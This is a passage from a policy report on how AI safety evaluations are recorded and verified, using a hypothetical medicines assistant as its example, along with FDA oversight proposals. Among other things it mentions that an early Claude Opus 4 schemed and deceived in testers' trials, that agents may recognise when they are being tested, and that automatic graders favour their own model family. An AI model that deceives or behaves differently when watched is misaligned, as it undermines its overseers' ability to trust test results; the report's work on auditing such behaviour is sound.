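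A missing comparison can also make a score hard to judge. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so its report showed progress but not whether the model matched human experts. When the reviewers added scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests, and the gaps on the other three were small enough that they could be chance. However, the experts took the harder format of the virology test, so that comparison makes the model look better than it should.

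These reports are now well over a year old, and their developers have since released much stronger models. The reviewers chose them because they were unusually detailed at the time, and thought reporting was improving. The counts describe the best practice of spring 2025, and someone would have to repeat the review to learn what best practice is today.

### Evaluation Cards and the wider record

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined far more results in much less depth. They gathered 101,843 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and used software to check which details were published with each score.

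The software checked for two settings, the model's randomness and the maximum length of its reply. For tests of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task in several steps, it also checked for the test's plan and limits. At least one of these was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The plan and limits were missing from every agent test. Even a complete entry would not be enough to repeat a test, because the list leaves out details such as the hardware.

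For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the collection contained one result from the developer and another from someone else. In these pairs, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, while the developers supplied none.

Few scores can be checked against a second report. Only one party, either the developer or an outsider, had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported on the same metric. Without the test settings, nobody can tell whether such a difference comes from a mistake, a different prompt or chance.

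Testers probably write down more than these figures show. Much of the data comes from public leaderboards, which may omit settings that a developer mentions in a long PDF or records only privately. If so, a regulator could ask for records that already exist.

The study also offers a simple way to avoid the confusion over the virology test. It labels each score with a full path, from the family of benchmarks down to the exact subset of questions and the scoring rule. The label for a model's score of 0.994 on "MATH", for example, shows that the score is its accuracy on the advanced problems in one 500-question version. A regulator could require the same label for any safety score with almost no extra work.

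### Reconstructing what an agent did

A stored answer is enough to re-mark a quiz question, but an agent's test record must also include the steps it took, because one of those may be where the danger lies. Suppose a later version of the medicines assistant can open a patient's medical record and send a prescription request to a pharmacy. A test log that reads "no unsafe request sent" does not show whether the assistant checked the patient's kidney function, lacked permission to send anything, or tried to send an unsafe request and ran into an error.

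Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, proposes a way to measure this gap. He asks whether an outsider could reconstruct, from what the test software kept, the decision that a safety claim depends on. The full method scores eight properties from 0 to 1:

- whether the record shows what the agent did
- whether it shows what the agent had permission to do
- what any monitoring system could see
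- which rules applied at that moment
- who was responsible
- whether someone could replay the decision under changed conditions
- whether the evidence is enough for the claim
- whether signs that the agent recognised the test could have distorted the result

The software released so far uses a simpler score based on twelve fields. Solozobov ran it on four sets of existing records that looked alike, and their scores ranged from 0.458 to 0.833. None of the records contained enough information to replay a decision. In a constructed example, a release check blocked a run whose raw log scored 0.542 and passed a version with better logging, which scored 0.667.

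This is an early demonstration by one researcher, who ran no new models and had records from only one real testing system. Nobody has shown that a high score predicts a sounder safety claim. But a regulator could already use the eight properties as questions to ask about any agent test. The replay result also points to a practical gap, because without replaying a decision, nobody can find out whether the agent would have behaved the same way if the monitoring system had been absent.

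### How much a clean run proves

With the full record of the kidney test, an outsider can work out how strong the result is. The earlier calculation for a rate of 1 in 1,000 works for any number of independent questions, *n*. If all of them get safe answers, the 95% upper limit on the rate of unsafe doses, *p*, follows from:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

With no failures in 3,000 questions, the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which is the rate the maker claims to be below. A single unsafe dose would raise the limit to about 0.16%, and the maker would then need roughly 4,700 questions in total, with no second failure, to get back to 0.1%.

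However, the maker's questions are not independent, because they are ten rewordings of 300 cases. If the assistant misses the kidney failure in a patient who writes "I've been on dialysis since March", it may well miss it in the other nine versions. Survey statisticians deal with such clusters by calculating an effective number of questions:

effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of rewordings per case and *ρ* measures how strongly their results are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (they always pass or fail together). With *ρ* at 0.1, the 3,000 questions are equivalent to about 1,580 independent ones, and the upper limit is about 0.19%. With *ρ* at 0.5, they are equivalent to about 545, and the limit is 0.55%. With *ρ* at 1, they are equivalent to 300, and the limit is 1%, ten times the maker's claim.

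A run with no failures can't show whether failures cluster. The best evidence is in the earlier run, which the maker could easily have thrown away. If all four standard doses in that run came from rewordings of one case, failures probably cluster, and the limit may be nearer 1%. Unless the maker can show otherwise, a cautious regulator would use 1%.

The rewordings are still worth having, because they test whether the assistant copes with different phrasing. They just do not replace new patients.

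After seeing the four failures in the earlier run, the maker changed the assistant's instructions and repeated the same questions, so the second run shows only that the new instructions work on questions the maker had already studied. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in testing. It recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for exploring, 70–80% for adjusting the set-up, and 20–30% that nobody looks at before the final test.

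If the maker followed these percentages with its 300 cases, it would have at most 90 for the final test, and passing all 90 would give an upper limit of 3.3%. The network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says that absolute numbers matter more. To support its claim, the maker needs about 3,000 new cases that it did not use to adjust the product.

Published scores often lack even a simple measure of uncertainty. The AAIMES Network's post *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its score on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%, so a rival model that scores 87% may be no better.

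NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a publication on statistics for AI testing, warns that common ways of analysing benchmarks can rest on unstated assumptions or misjudge uncertainty. In that publication, NIST tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with statistical models that separate question difficulty from other sources of variation. An outsider needs the result for every question, not just the average, to use this more careful kind of method.

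### Answers that change from run to run

A test record that names the language model but not its supplier is incomplete, because two suppliers can run the same model with different results. For example, one may store the model's numbers less precisely to save money. A model's answers can also still vary somewhat when its randomness is set to zero, according to the International Network, partly because of how suppliers process requests in batches. Even a complete record does not prove that patients get the version that was tested.

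Repeating each question helps find rare failures. Suppose the assistant gives one particular patient the standard dose 2% of the time. One conversation has a 2% chance of catching this, and 50 conversations have a 64% chance. But the 50 conversations don't show how the assistant treats other patients, so, like rewordings, they can't replace new cases.

The tester also has to decide how to combine the results of repeated attempts. AI developers often report "pass@k", which counts a question as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds. This makes sense when testing for a dangerous skill, because an attacker can keep trying. For the medicines assistant, it would count nine replies recommending an overdose and one safe reply as a success. A patient asks once and may act on the reply, so the maker should count a case as failed if any attempt is unsafe. If the record includes every reply, an outsider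 can do this calculation whatever the maker chose to report.

Researchers study the consistency of agents as a topic of its own. Solozobov quotes Rabanser and colleagues, who tested fourteen models on two agent benchmarks and found that many agents still fail in practice despite rising accuracy scores. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) pointed NIST to work on agent reliability by the university's researchers as directly relevant to the draft.

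### Who marks the answers

Pharmacists could mark 3,000 conversations, but it would be slow and expensive, and the maker would have to pay for it again after every change. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between rigour, practicality and scale. Usually, a program or a second language model does the marking instead. A program that searches for milligrams gives the same conversation the same mark every time, but misses "take your usual two tablets". A language model would probably catch that phrase, but its mistakes are harder to predict.

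In a discussion paper, the FDA proposes for comment that graders be independent of both the device maker and the foundation model's developer. Innolitics quotes the paper as saying this expectation "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". Research cited by McCaslin and colleagues supports this expectation, because it found that automatic graders recognised answers from their own model family and scored them more favourably.

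For the medicines assistant, this would rule out a grader from the company that supplies its foundation model. Switching to another company's model may not be enough, because the assistant's maker could still write the marking instructions, try several graders and keep the most lenient. Someone else would have to choose the grader and control its instructions.

It also matters that the grader and the control use different methods. Suppose the control is the separate program that holds back doses, and both it and the grader recognise a dose by looking for a number followed by "mg". When the assistant writes "take your usual two tablets", the program lets the message through and the grader marks it as safe. The test would then show no failure, because both miss doses written any other way.

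The record must also include the automatic grader's error rate. The International Network advises testers to compare the grader with human judgments on a representative sample. This works well for common errors but can fail completely for rare ones. If 1 reply in 1,000 is unsafe, a random sample of 200 replies will contain no unsafe reply about 82% of the time. A grader that marked every reply as safe would then agree perfectly with the human judges.

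A high agreement rate is no better as a target. Innolitics describes a method it presented to the FDA in 2024, where engineers and radiologists audit a model grader against acceptance rates above 95%. That may suit a task where errors are common, but in the kidney test a grader could agree with pharmacists 99.9% of the time and still miss every unsafe dose.

The invented record uses planted replies to measure how many unsafe replies the grader misses. Pharmacists write 300 unsafe replies in the assistant's style and mix them with safe ones, and the grader catches 291, or 97%. Correcting for the misses means dividing the upper limit by 0.97, which raises it from 0.1% to 0.103%, so the grader is a much smaller problem than the reworded questions. This holds only if the planted replies resemble the assistant's real mistakes. Real failures from earlier runs are better material, which is another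 reason to keep them.

The maker should also have pharmacists check some of the replies the grader marked safe. If they review only the replies it flagged as unsafe, they will correct false alarms but never find overdoses it missed, so every correction will improve the score.

### Leaked questions and faulty ones

The AAIMES Network proposes that testers detect contamination by withholding part of every benchmark as a control. If a model scores 95% on the published part and 80% on an equally hard unreleased part, it was probably trained on the published questions. The network adds that developers can use released questions to generate similar ones for training, so a small reserve gives little protection. PYMNTS reports in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* that NIST has started a programme to test models on unseen data, beginning with models that handle both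 images and text.

Questions can leak even if nobody publishes them. Each time the maker runs the kidney test, it sends all 3,000 questions to the foundation model's supplier, which might keep them and train on them. The record should therefore list every company that has received the questions and show whether its terms allow it to store them.

Faulty questions are hard to notice because the score looks normal. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, had lost its value as a test. According to the research group Epoch AI, models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. McCaslin and colleagues cite an analysis in which scores on several biology benchmarks levelled off well below 100%, which suggests errors in the questions or answers.

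An answer key that rejects correct answers on a test of weapons knowledge makes the model look safer than it is. On the kidney test, the same fault would make the assistant look worse, so the maker would have strong reason to find it. The maker has much less reason to look for an outdated dose range in the answer key that lets an overdose pass. After a few rounds of correction, most of the remaining faults may favour the maker.

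Testers should check the answer key before anyone sees the assistant's answers. Two pharmacists can separately work out the safe range for each case and record where they disagree. They are most likely to disagree about patients with unusual combinations of illnesses and medicines, who may also be most at risk. Many testers would drop these disputed cases. If the maker drops 20 of them, its claim no longer covers patients like these, and it must state that in the record.

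### Runs that nobody reports

Suppose the assistant's true rate of unsafe doses is 1 in 1,000. A test with 3,000 new, independent questions has a 5% chance of finding no unsafe doses. If the maker runs five such tests, the chance that at least one finds none is about 23%, and with twenty tests it is 64%. Anyone who sees only that test will take it for strong evidence.

Developers of general-purpose models have more ways to select favorable results. McCaslin and colleagues cite research on tests of general ability, which found that companies tried several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks, or compared their models with outdated scores from competitors. In safety testing, a company can report results only for a model with its safeguards on, which makes the model look less dangerous than it would be if users got around them. McCaslin and colleagues also note that the drug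 company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

A plan signed before the first run prevents much of this, provided someone outside the company holds a copy. The network's glossary defines preregistration to include drafting and approving the report of results before the testers start work with the model. Public examples are still rare. None of the 635 benchmarks that Reuel and colleagues studied had a link to a registered plan, although this may be partly because nobody had filled in a new field.

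A plan does not show how many times the maker ran the test. A log that nobody can alter undetected would show this, but a regulator could also compare the maker's list of runs with records that the maker does not control. The supplier of the foundation model charges for use, so its bills show roughly how much text the maker sent and when. If the maker reports two full runs and the bills suggest nine, the regulator can ask about the difference.

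### Keeping the details confidential

Developers have two reasonable objections to handing over all this. The questions in a biological weapons test may contain dangerous knowledge, and a model's best answers may contain even more. Publishing a test also contaminates it for later models, which may be trained on it.

Both objections apply to publishing the record, but a regulator can see it in confidence. The AAIMES Network suggests different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developers who have to fix the problems. The public might get a description of how the testers built and checked the question set, perhaps with made-up examples, while a government institute sees the actual questions.

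STREAM applies the same idea to public reports. A developer can black out the name of a virus in a sample question, or leave out a sensitive detail altogether, if an independent body has seen the withheld information and confirms this in the report. Reed and colleagues point out that publishing a single sample question carries much less risk of contamination than publishing a whole benchmark. They recommend the same approach for elicitation methods, which could help attackers or have commercial value.

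The FDA is considering something similar for medical devices. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency is asking whether qualified third parties could keep the test questions, run parts of the assessment or provide the experts who mark the answers. It has also raised the idea of a voluntary, confidential file of information that a foundation model's developer would give the FDA and device makers could refer to in their own applications. Innolitics notes that the agency sees "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make such a file useful.

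Confidential access works better for some tests than for others. Questions about kidney dosing are not dangerous, so the maker of the medicines assistant has no good reason to withhold them from the regulator and only has to keep them away from companies that train models. Anyone reviewing a test on biological weapons needs security clearance and enough expertise to judge the answers, and few people have both.

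The value of a third party's confirmation also depends on what the third party did. "We re-marked 200 transcripts and disagreed with the grader on three" is evidence about the test, while "We received the full elicitation details" confirms only receipt. A useful statement would therefore set out what the third party saw, checked and found. It would also disclose any ties to the developer, as the AAIMES Network already expects of anyone who publishes an evaluation.

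## Showing that the tested model is the released model

Even a complete and honest test record may describe a version of the product that no patient uses. Device makers guard against this with configuration management. They identify every part of a product, record which parts make up each release, and control changes to them. For ordinary software, this lets a maker rebuild the exact version it tested. The maker of the hypothetical medicines assistant cannot do that, because the most important part runs on another company's computers.

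### Components the maker did not develop

Nearly all medical device software contains parts that someone else wrote. IEC 62304, the software life cycle standard, calls them "software of unknown provenance". The term covers generally available software not developed for a medical device, such as an operating system, and older software without adequate development records.

The standard allows such components, but the maker must record each one's name, manufacturer and exact version. If a failure could injure someone, the maker must also state what the component has to do, how well it has to do it, and what hardware and software it needs. The maker then checks whether any of the known faults published by the supplier could contribute to a hazard.

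This works well for the program that stores the assistant's drug database. If the supplier lists a fault in version 14.2 that makes searches for accented names return nothing, the maker can reproduce the fault, see which medicines it affects and work around it.

A foundation model also fits the definition, but each condition is harder to meet. The maker can require the model to notice when a patient mentions dialysis, but the supplier has not promised that it will. The supplier typically publishes a model report rather than a list of faults. The report may warn that the model sometimes gives inaccurate answers, but the maker cannot reproduce or work around a fault described so generally. Even recording the exact version is difficult.

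### Why a model name is not an identity

Suppliers often offer a model under a general name that points to the latest version and a dated name that is meant to keep pointing to the same version. A maker should use the dated name, but that normally fixes only the weights. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the FDA's discussion paper, mentions other parts that can change, including prompts, guardrails and the way the device retrieves information. For the medicines assistant, the configuration would include at least these parts.

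| Part | Who controls it | What could differ under the same model name |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Supplier | Further training; numbers rounded to save memory |
| Serving software and hardware | Supplier | How the computers group requests and choose each next word |
| Supplier's own instructions and filters | Supplier | Which questions the model refuses |
| Maker's instructions | Maker | Whether the assistant asks about kidney disease first |
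| Drug database and search method | Maker | Which dose range the model sees |
| Program that holds back doses | Maker | Which medicines it covers |
| Settings | Maker | Randomness; maximum length of a reply |

A released model's behaviour also depends on its instructions and the systems that serve it. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), Anthropic described faults in its serving systems that had made Claude's answers worse for weeks. One fault sent requests to the wrong type of server, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to one model. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting.

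### What a fingerprint proves

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing a single number in the weights gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. A developer can therefore give a regulator the fingerprint of the tested weights without revealing the weights themselves. If the released weights later produce the same code, the two files are identical.

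Matching fingerprints prove only that the weights are unchanged. The fingerprint of Grok's weights could have stayed the same when someone edited its instructions. A mismatch can be a false alarm, because saving the same weights in another file format changes the fingerprint but not the model's answers.

A maker can cover more of the configuration by fingerprinting every file, listing the fingerprints together with the settings, and fingerprinting the list. A change to any listed part then changes the final fingerprint. The maker of the assistant can do this for its instructions, its database and the program that holds back doses, but not for the foundation model, because it never receives the model file.

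A fingerprint identifies a file but doesn't show that a server is running it. A developer could hand over the correct fingerprint and still use a different model to serve patients.

### The Llama 4 case

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta's announcement advertised a score of 1417, which put Maverick in second place on LMArena, a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

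However, the ranked model was not the one people could download. Meta called it an "experimental chat version" in its announcement, and it tended to write long, chatty answers with many emojis. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to voters. When the site added the released version, it ranked about 32nd. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before the release.

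Meta had disclosed the difference in three words, but few readers would have understood from them that the score did not apply to the model they were downloading. Outsiders could prove the gap because they could test the released weights. If Meta had offered Maverick only through its own servers, outsiders would have had much less evidence.

### Early versions and missing safeguards

Developers often have good reasons to test for dangerous capabilities on a model that differs from the one they release. A trial with experts can take weeks, and training may continue until shortly before release. Testing early also leaves time to fix any problems.

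Developers remove safeguards for some tests because refusals can hide a model's capabilities. To find out what an attacker could get by defeating the safeguards, they test a "helpful-only" version, trained to follow instructions without refusing. Its score indicates how much harm the safeguards have to prevent. Developers need to test the released configuration separately to find out whether the safeguards prevent that harm.

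Results from an early version can also make the released model look worse than it is. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published this finding in its 2025 model report and said it had since largely fixed the problem. Apollo's result was sound evidence about the early version, but readers depended mainly on Anthropic for evidence about the released model.

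STREAM already asks developers to estimate how far the tested and released versions differ. To let a regulator check that estimate, the record would need to state:

- the exact version behind each result, with its fingerprint
- what training or other changes came between that version and the release
- which safeguards were on, and how the developer removed the others
- results from both versions on the same questions

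The last item requires many questions. Suppose an early version scores 62% on 100 virology questions and the released model scores 64%. If the two scores are treated as separate samples, the released model could plausibly be as much as 15 points better on questions of this kind. With 1,000 questions and the same scores, it could plausibly be up to about 6 points better. Using stored transcripts to compare the two models' answers question by question usually narrows the range further.

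### Testing for a silent substitution

A regulator can check what a service is running by comparing its replies with those from a trusted copy of the model. Because a model's replies vary even when the prompt is the same, the tester sends the same prompts many times to both and measures how different the two sets of replies are, rather than looking for word-for-word matches. The tester then mixes all the replies, splits them at random into two sets and measures the difference again, repeating this thousands of times. If the original difference is larger than in 95% of the random splits, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

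Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed a test of this kind in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They tried it on models they had deliberately altered, for example by rounding the weights. With about ten replies per prompt, it detected the median alteration 77% of the time. They then applied it to 31 commercial services offering four Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. The difference might have had an innocent reason, such as saving memory, but customers could not have detected it from the model's name.

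If the weights are public, the method is cheap and the regulator can use it without the supplier's help. For a closed model, the regulator has to get its trusted answers elsewhere. It could use the stored transcripts of the original safety test, provided they include enough repeated replies to the same prompts. Innolitics proposed a simpler check to the FDA in 2024, in which a device maker repeats a performance test every night to detect whether a cloud provider has changed the model without notice.

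*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Will Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that tests based only on text struggle to detect subtle or adaptive model substitutions. A supplier that wants to deceive the tester might send only some requests to a cheaper model. If it diverts 1 request in 20, only about 12 of the 250 replies a tester collects will come from the substitute. The supplier might also recognise the test prompts and always answer those with the real model. A regulator can make the prompts harder to recognise by using ordinary customer accounts and questions that look like those of patients.

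Cai and colleagues found stronger evidence in the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word, but many suppliers do not reveal them. A difference in the answers shows only that the old test results may no longer apply, not that the service is less safe.

### Hardware that attests what it ran

Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. Testers can use it to tie a score to particular weights, even when the developer wants to keep the weights secret and the tester wants to keep the questions secret:

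1. The developer and the tester agree on the program that will run the test.
2. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the tester sends in the encrypted questions.
3. The processor takes the fingerprints of the program, the weights and the questions.
4. The program runs the test inside the sealed area and releases only the agreed results.
5. The processor signs a statement that links the results to the fingerprints, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
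6. Anyone with the manufacturer's public key can check the signature.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype of this arrangement for *Attestable Audits* (2025) and used it to run standard benchmarks on a Llama 3.1 model. The added computing time can be small. Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that the secure mode of Nvidia's H100 chips slowed typical language model requests by less than 7% and barely slowed larger models.

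The signed statement covers only the test, so the developer could still serve a different model afterwards. To rule this out, the service the public uses has to run on the same kind of hardware and issue signed statements with the same fingerprint for the weights. For the medicines assistant, the statements would also have to cover the maker's instructions and the program that holds back doses, which may run on other machines.

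The signature is also only as trustworthy as the chip. TEE.fail, published in October 2025, describes an attack that extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD server chips using equipment that cost less than $1,000. With a stolen signing key, an attacker can forge the statements. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which remote hackers lack but the developer under examination may have, since it may own the machine. The test would be safer on a computer that a third party keeps locked up.

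### Cryptographic proofs of a result

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, a code that fixes them without revealing them. It then runs the model on the test questions and produces a proof that the answers came from the committed weights. A regulator can check the proof quickly without seeing the weights. South and colleagues demonstrated this for a range of models in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024). A zkSNARK is a short proof that reveals nothing beyond the truth of a statement.

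The proofs are slow to produce. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights, although the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At that speed, proving 3,000 kidney conversations one after another, with one run each, would take about 31 days. Leading models are much larger, and agents produce far longer records than a patient's question does.

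These methods also work with whole numbers, so the developer has to approximate the model's decimals. The proof then applies to a slightly different model from the one patients use, and somebody has to show that the difference does not matter. For now, attested hardware looks more practical for a full safety test, and a developer could reserve proofs for small models or a sample of the questions.

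### Building on another company's model

All these checks are easier for a company that holds the weights. The Norwegian Directorate of Health notes that device makers who use other companies' foundation models often have limited information about the models' architecture, training methods and data, which makes it hard to ensure quality and safety. According to Hall Render, the FDA's paper says the underlying model may influence what a device refuses to answer and how it formats its output.

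The maker of the medicines assistant could download an open model and run it on its own computers. It could then take the fingerprint itself and keep the file for as long as it sells the product. But it still would not know what was in the training data, and it would have to run the model securely itself.

Otherwise the maker has to rely on its contract with the supplier. Hall Render advises companies to review contract terms, including those on versions, audit rights and notice of updates. Ideally, the supplier would promise to keep the tested version available, give notice before changing anything that affects its answers, and state in each reply which version produced it. A small maker may have little power to get such terms from a supplier with millions of other customers.

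### The FDA's master file proposal

In August 2026, the FDA suggested a confidential file called a Foundation Model Device Master File. It would let a model's developer give the agency information without disclosing it to the developer's customers. The agency already has a master file programme for devices. In an interview with MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared the proposal with the FDA's practice for drugs. A company that makes gel capsules may not want to tell a drug maker what is in them, but the FDA needs to know the ingredients to assess a drug that uses the capsules.

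The maker of the medicines assistant would ask the developer for permission to cite the file in its own application. The FDA's reviewers could then read the file alongside the maker's tests, while the maker might never see it. Summaries by Hall Render and Innolitics show what the file might contain:

- the model's architecture and where its training data came from
- supported uses, known limitations and ways the model fails
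- results on healthcare benchmarks, including results for different groups of patients
- safety guardrails
- commitments to notify makers of updates, and whether audit logs are available

IEC 62304 expects a maker to find out much of this about software of unknown provenance. However, neither summary mentions a fingerprint of the weights. Without a fingerprint or another exact identifier, a file could accurately describe one version while patients use another. The FDA could fix this by requiring a separate entry for each version and asking makers to cite the entry for the version they tested.

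The trade publication Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the file would not authorise the model for any medical use. The device maker would still have to show that its own device is safe and effective, because the FDA's view is that it has to judge the finished device, including the maker's instructions and controls.

### Arguments over the master file

Hall Render says that because many device makers use the same few models, one file could replace many overlapping submissions and help the FDA review them consistently. It adds that a developer could take part in device regulation without becoming legally responsible for a particular device. Innolitics suggests that this kind of disclosure could also help a developer stand out from competitors, because the developer's customers could get their products cleared more easily.

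Developers might still decline, as the FDA recognises. Medical devices probably bring in a small share of a large AI company's revenue, while a promise to give notice of every update could slow changes for all its customers. A written list of failures might also help someone suing the company. Confidentiality may also be incomplete. Covington's *Could FDA Model Master Files Facilitate Use of Third-Party AI Models* (2025), which discusses the equivalent files for drugs, warns prospective holders that some information about those files is public.

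Even if every developer took part, the proposal would have another weakness, because the maker is responsible for the device but may not be allowed to read the file. Suppose the file shows that the model often overlooks dialysis when a patient writes in Spanish. The FDA's reviewer would know about this hazard, but the maker, which has to add a risk control for it, would not. The reviewer could ask for more tests in Spanish, but by then the maker would have finished its design. It would be better to tell makers about the known failures and reserve the architecture and training data for the FDA.

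*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers have asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for generative AI devices, arguing that the companies that make these tools are best equipped to evaluate them. This is a good argument for holding the company responsible rather than the doctor. It is weaker when the company rents the model from a supplier, because the company can test how the model behaves but cannot see how the supplier built it or when the supplier changes it.

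The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and foundation model providers, wants the FDA to evaluate performance on specific tasks under a device's intended conditions of use. If the FDA agrees, a model developer's general healthcare scores would add little to an application. The entries on known failures, exact versions and notice of updates would be more useful, because a device maker can't produce them by testing its own device.

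## Recording changes and deciding when to test again

The FDA analysed 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them (7.7%) to software failures. In 192 of those 242 (79%), the maker had introduced the fault by changing the software after its first release. The agency published these figures in its 2002 guidance, *General Principles of Software Validation*. It has since replaced part of that guidance with *Computer Software Assurance*, but the advice on changes still applies.

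The figures show that a regulator who examined these products only before sale would have missed most of the faults, because they did not exist yet. This is not evidence that changing a product is riskier than releasing it. A product has one first release and may then change for ten years, so most of the opportunities to introduce a fault come after release.

The FDA explains that software is complex, so a small change in one place can have large effects elsewhere. It advises makers to confirm after any change that the whole product still does its job.

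### What a change record contains

The FDA recommends that each change to an approved product have its own "mini life cycle", including testing. Suppose patients complain that the medicines assistant's replies are too long, and an engineer proposes an instruction that limits them to 60 words. The record of that change might look like this:

| Step | What the maker records | The invented change |
|---|---|---|
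| Request | What should change, why, and who asked | Limit replies to 60 words, because patients find them too long |
| Impact assessment | Which parts change, what depends on them, and which hazards could get worse | Only the instructions change. The program that holds back doses does not use them, but the model might drop warnings to save words |
| Affected rows of the matrix | Every hazard whose risk control, requirement or test the change touches | Kidney failure (HAZ-07), because the model writes the referral to a pharmacist. Dangerous combinations of medicines (HAZ-12), because the model writes that warning too |
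| Retesting | Whether the change works, and whether anything else got worse | Replies average 52 words and the referrals are intact. The warning about combinations is missing from 9 of 500 conversations, up from 1 |
| Approval | Who decided, on what evidence, and who objected | A pharmacist who did not work on the change rejects it. The engineer exempts warnings from the limit and repeats the tests on new conversations. One warning is missing, and the pharmacist approves |
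| Release | Date, version, fingerprint of the configuration, and how to restore the old version | Version 3.2, with version 3.1 ready to restore |

Regression testing means rerunning tests that a product has already passed to find out whether a change has damaged something else. It works only if the maker has kept the earlier results. For example, a new version that omits nine warnings in 500 conversations has a success rate of 98.2%, which might look acceptable to someone who did not know that the previous version omitted only one. The FDA warns that makers who fail to archive their tests and results can face much more work and expense after a change.

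The impact assessment determines how much the maker has to retest. For ordinary software, engineers can do much of it by reading the requirements, design and source code to find out what depends on the part they want to change. A well-documented structure lets them rule out the rest. This saves a lot of money, but it also makes the assessment the step where mistakes are easiest to make. A maker who writes "no effect on safety" has no reason to run any safety test, so an inspector with limited time might start with the changes the maker decided not to test.

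### Changes that the FDA authorises in advance

A significant change to an authorised device can require a new application to the FDA, which would be slow for a maker who wants to retrain a model every few months. Under a predetermined change control plan, the maker lists the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews the plan as part of the original application. The maker can then make those changes without applying again. Covington notes that the agency accepted such plans as early as 2020, before Congress had authorised them.

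The FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan has three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The specific changes the maker intends to make. For the medicines assistant, this could be adding new medicines to its list.
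- **Modification protocol.** How the maker will develop, test and release each change, with pass marks. Two pharmacists might separately enter the dose range for each new medicine, after which the maker runs the kidney test for it.
- **Impact assessment.** The benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the protocol deals with the risks. A longer list might, for example, make the assistant more likely to confuse medicines with similar names.

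A maker cannot use a plan for every kind of change. The maker of the UpDoc insulin app, for example, could not use its plan to let a language model choose doses. A maker also cannot use a plan to change what the product is for, so the maker of the medicines assistant could not use one to start advising parents about doses for children. Nor can a plan cover a change as vague as "improve the model", because the FDA has to know what it is authorising and how the maker will test it. If a change fails the tests in the plan, the maker may not release it under the plan.

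According to *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, the law firm Fenwick's summary of a related FDA proposal, the maker keeps internal records of minor changes within the plan, while changes outside it need a "focused review" or a new submission.

Few makers use these plans. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that Louis and colleagues found a plan for 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. This may mean that the plans are hard to write, or only that most makers don't expect to change their models often.

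Innolitics describes the plan as "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved". This is an advantage for a regulator, but the plan depends on the maker correctly predicting what a change could affect, and for language models those predictions are often wrong.

### Why a small model update needs a full retest

An engineer can check that the program that holds back doses never uses the code that formats dates, but nobody can make a similar check on a foundation model's weights, because the same numbers contribute to many behaviours. Fine-tuning, which is further training on one task, adjusts those shared numbers, and experiments have shown that it can change the model's behaviour well beyond that task.

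In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher trained five language models to sound warmer. The models' error rates on factual and medical questions rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and they became more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. Models trained to sound colder mostly kept their accuracy, so the warmth, rather than the retraining itself, seems to have caused the extra errors.

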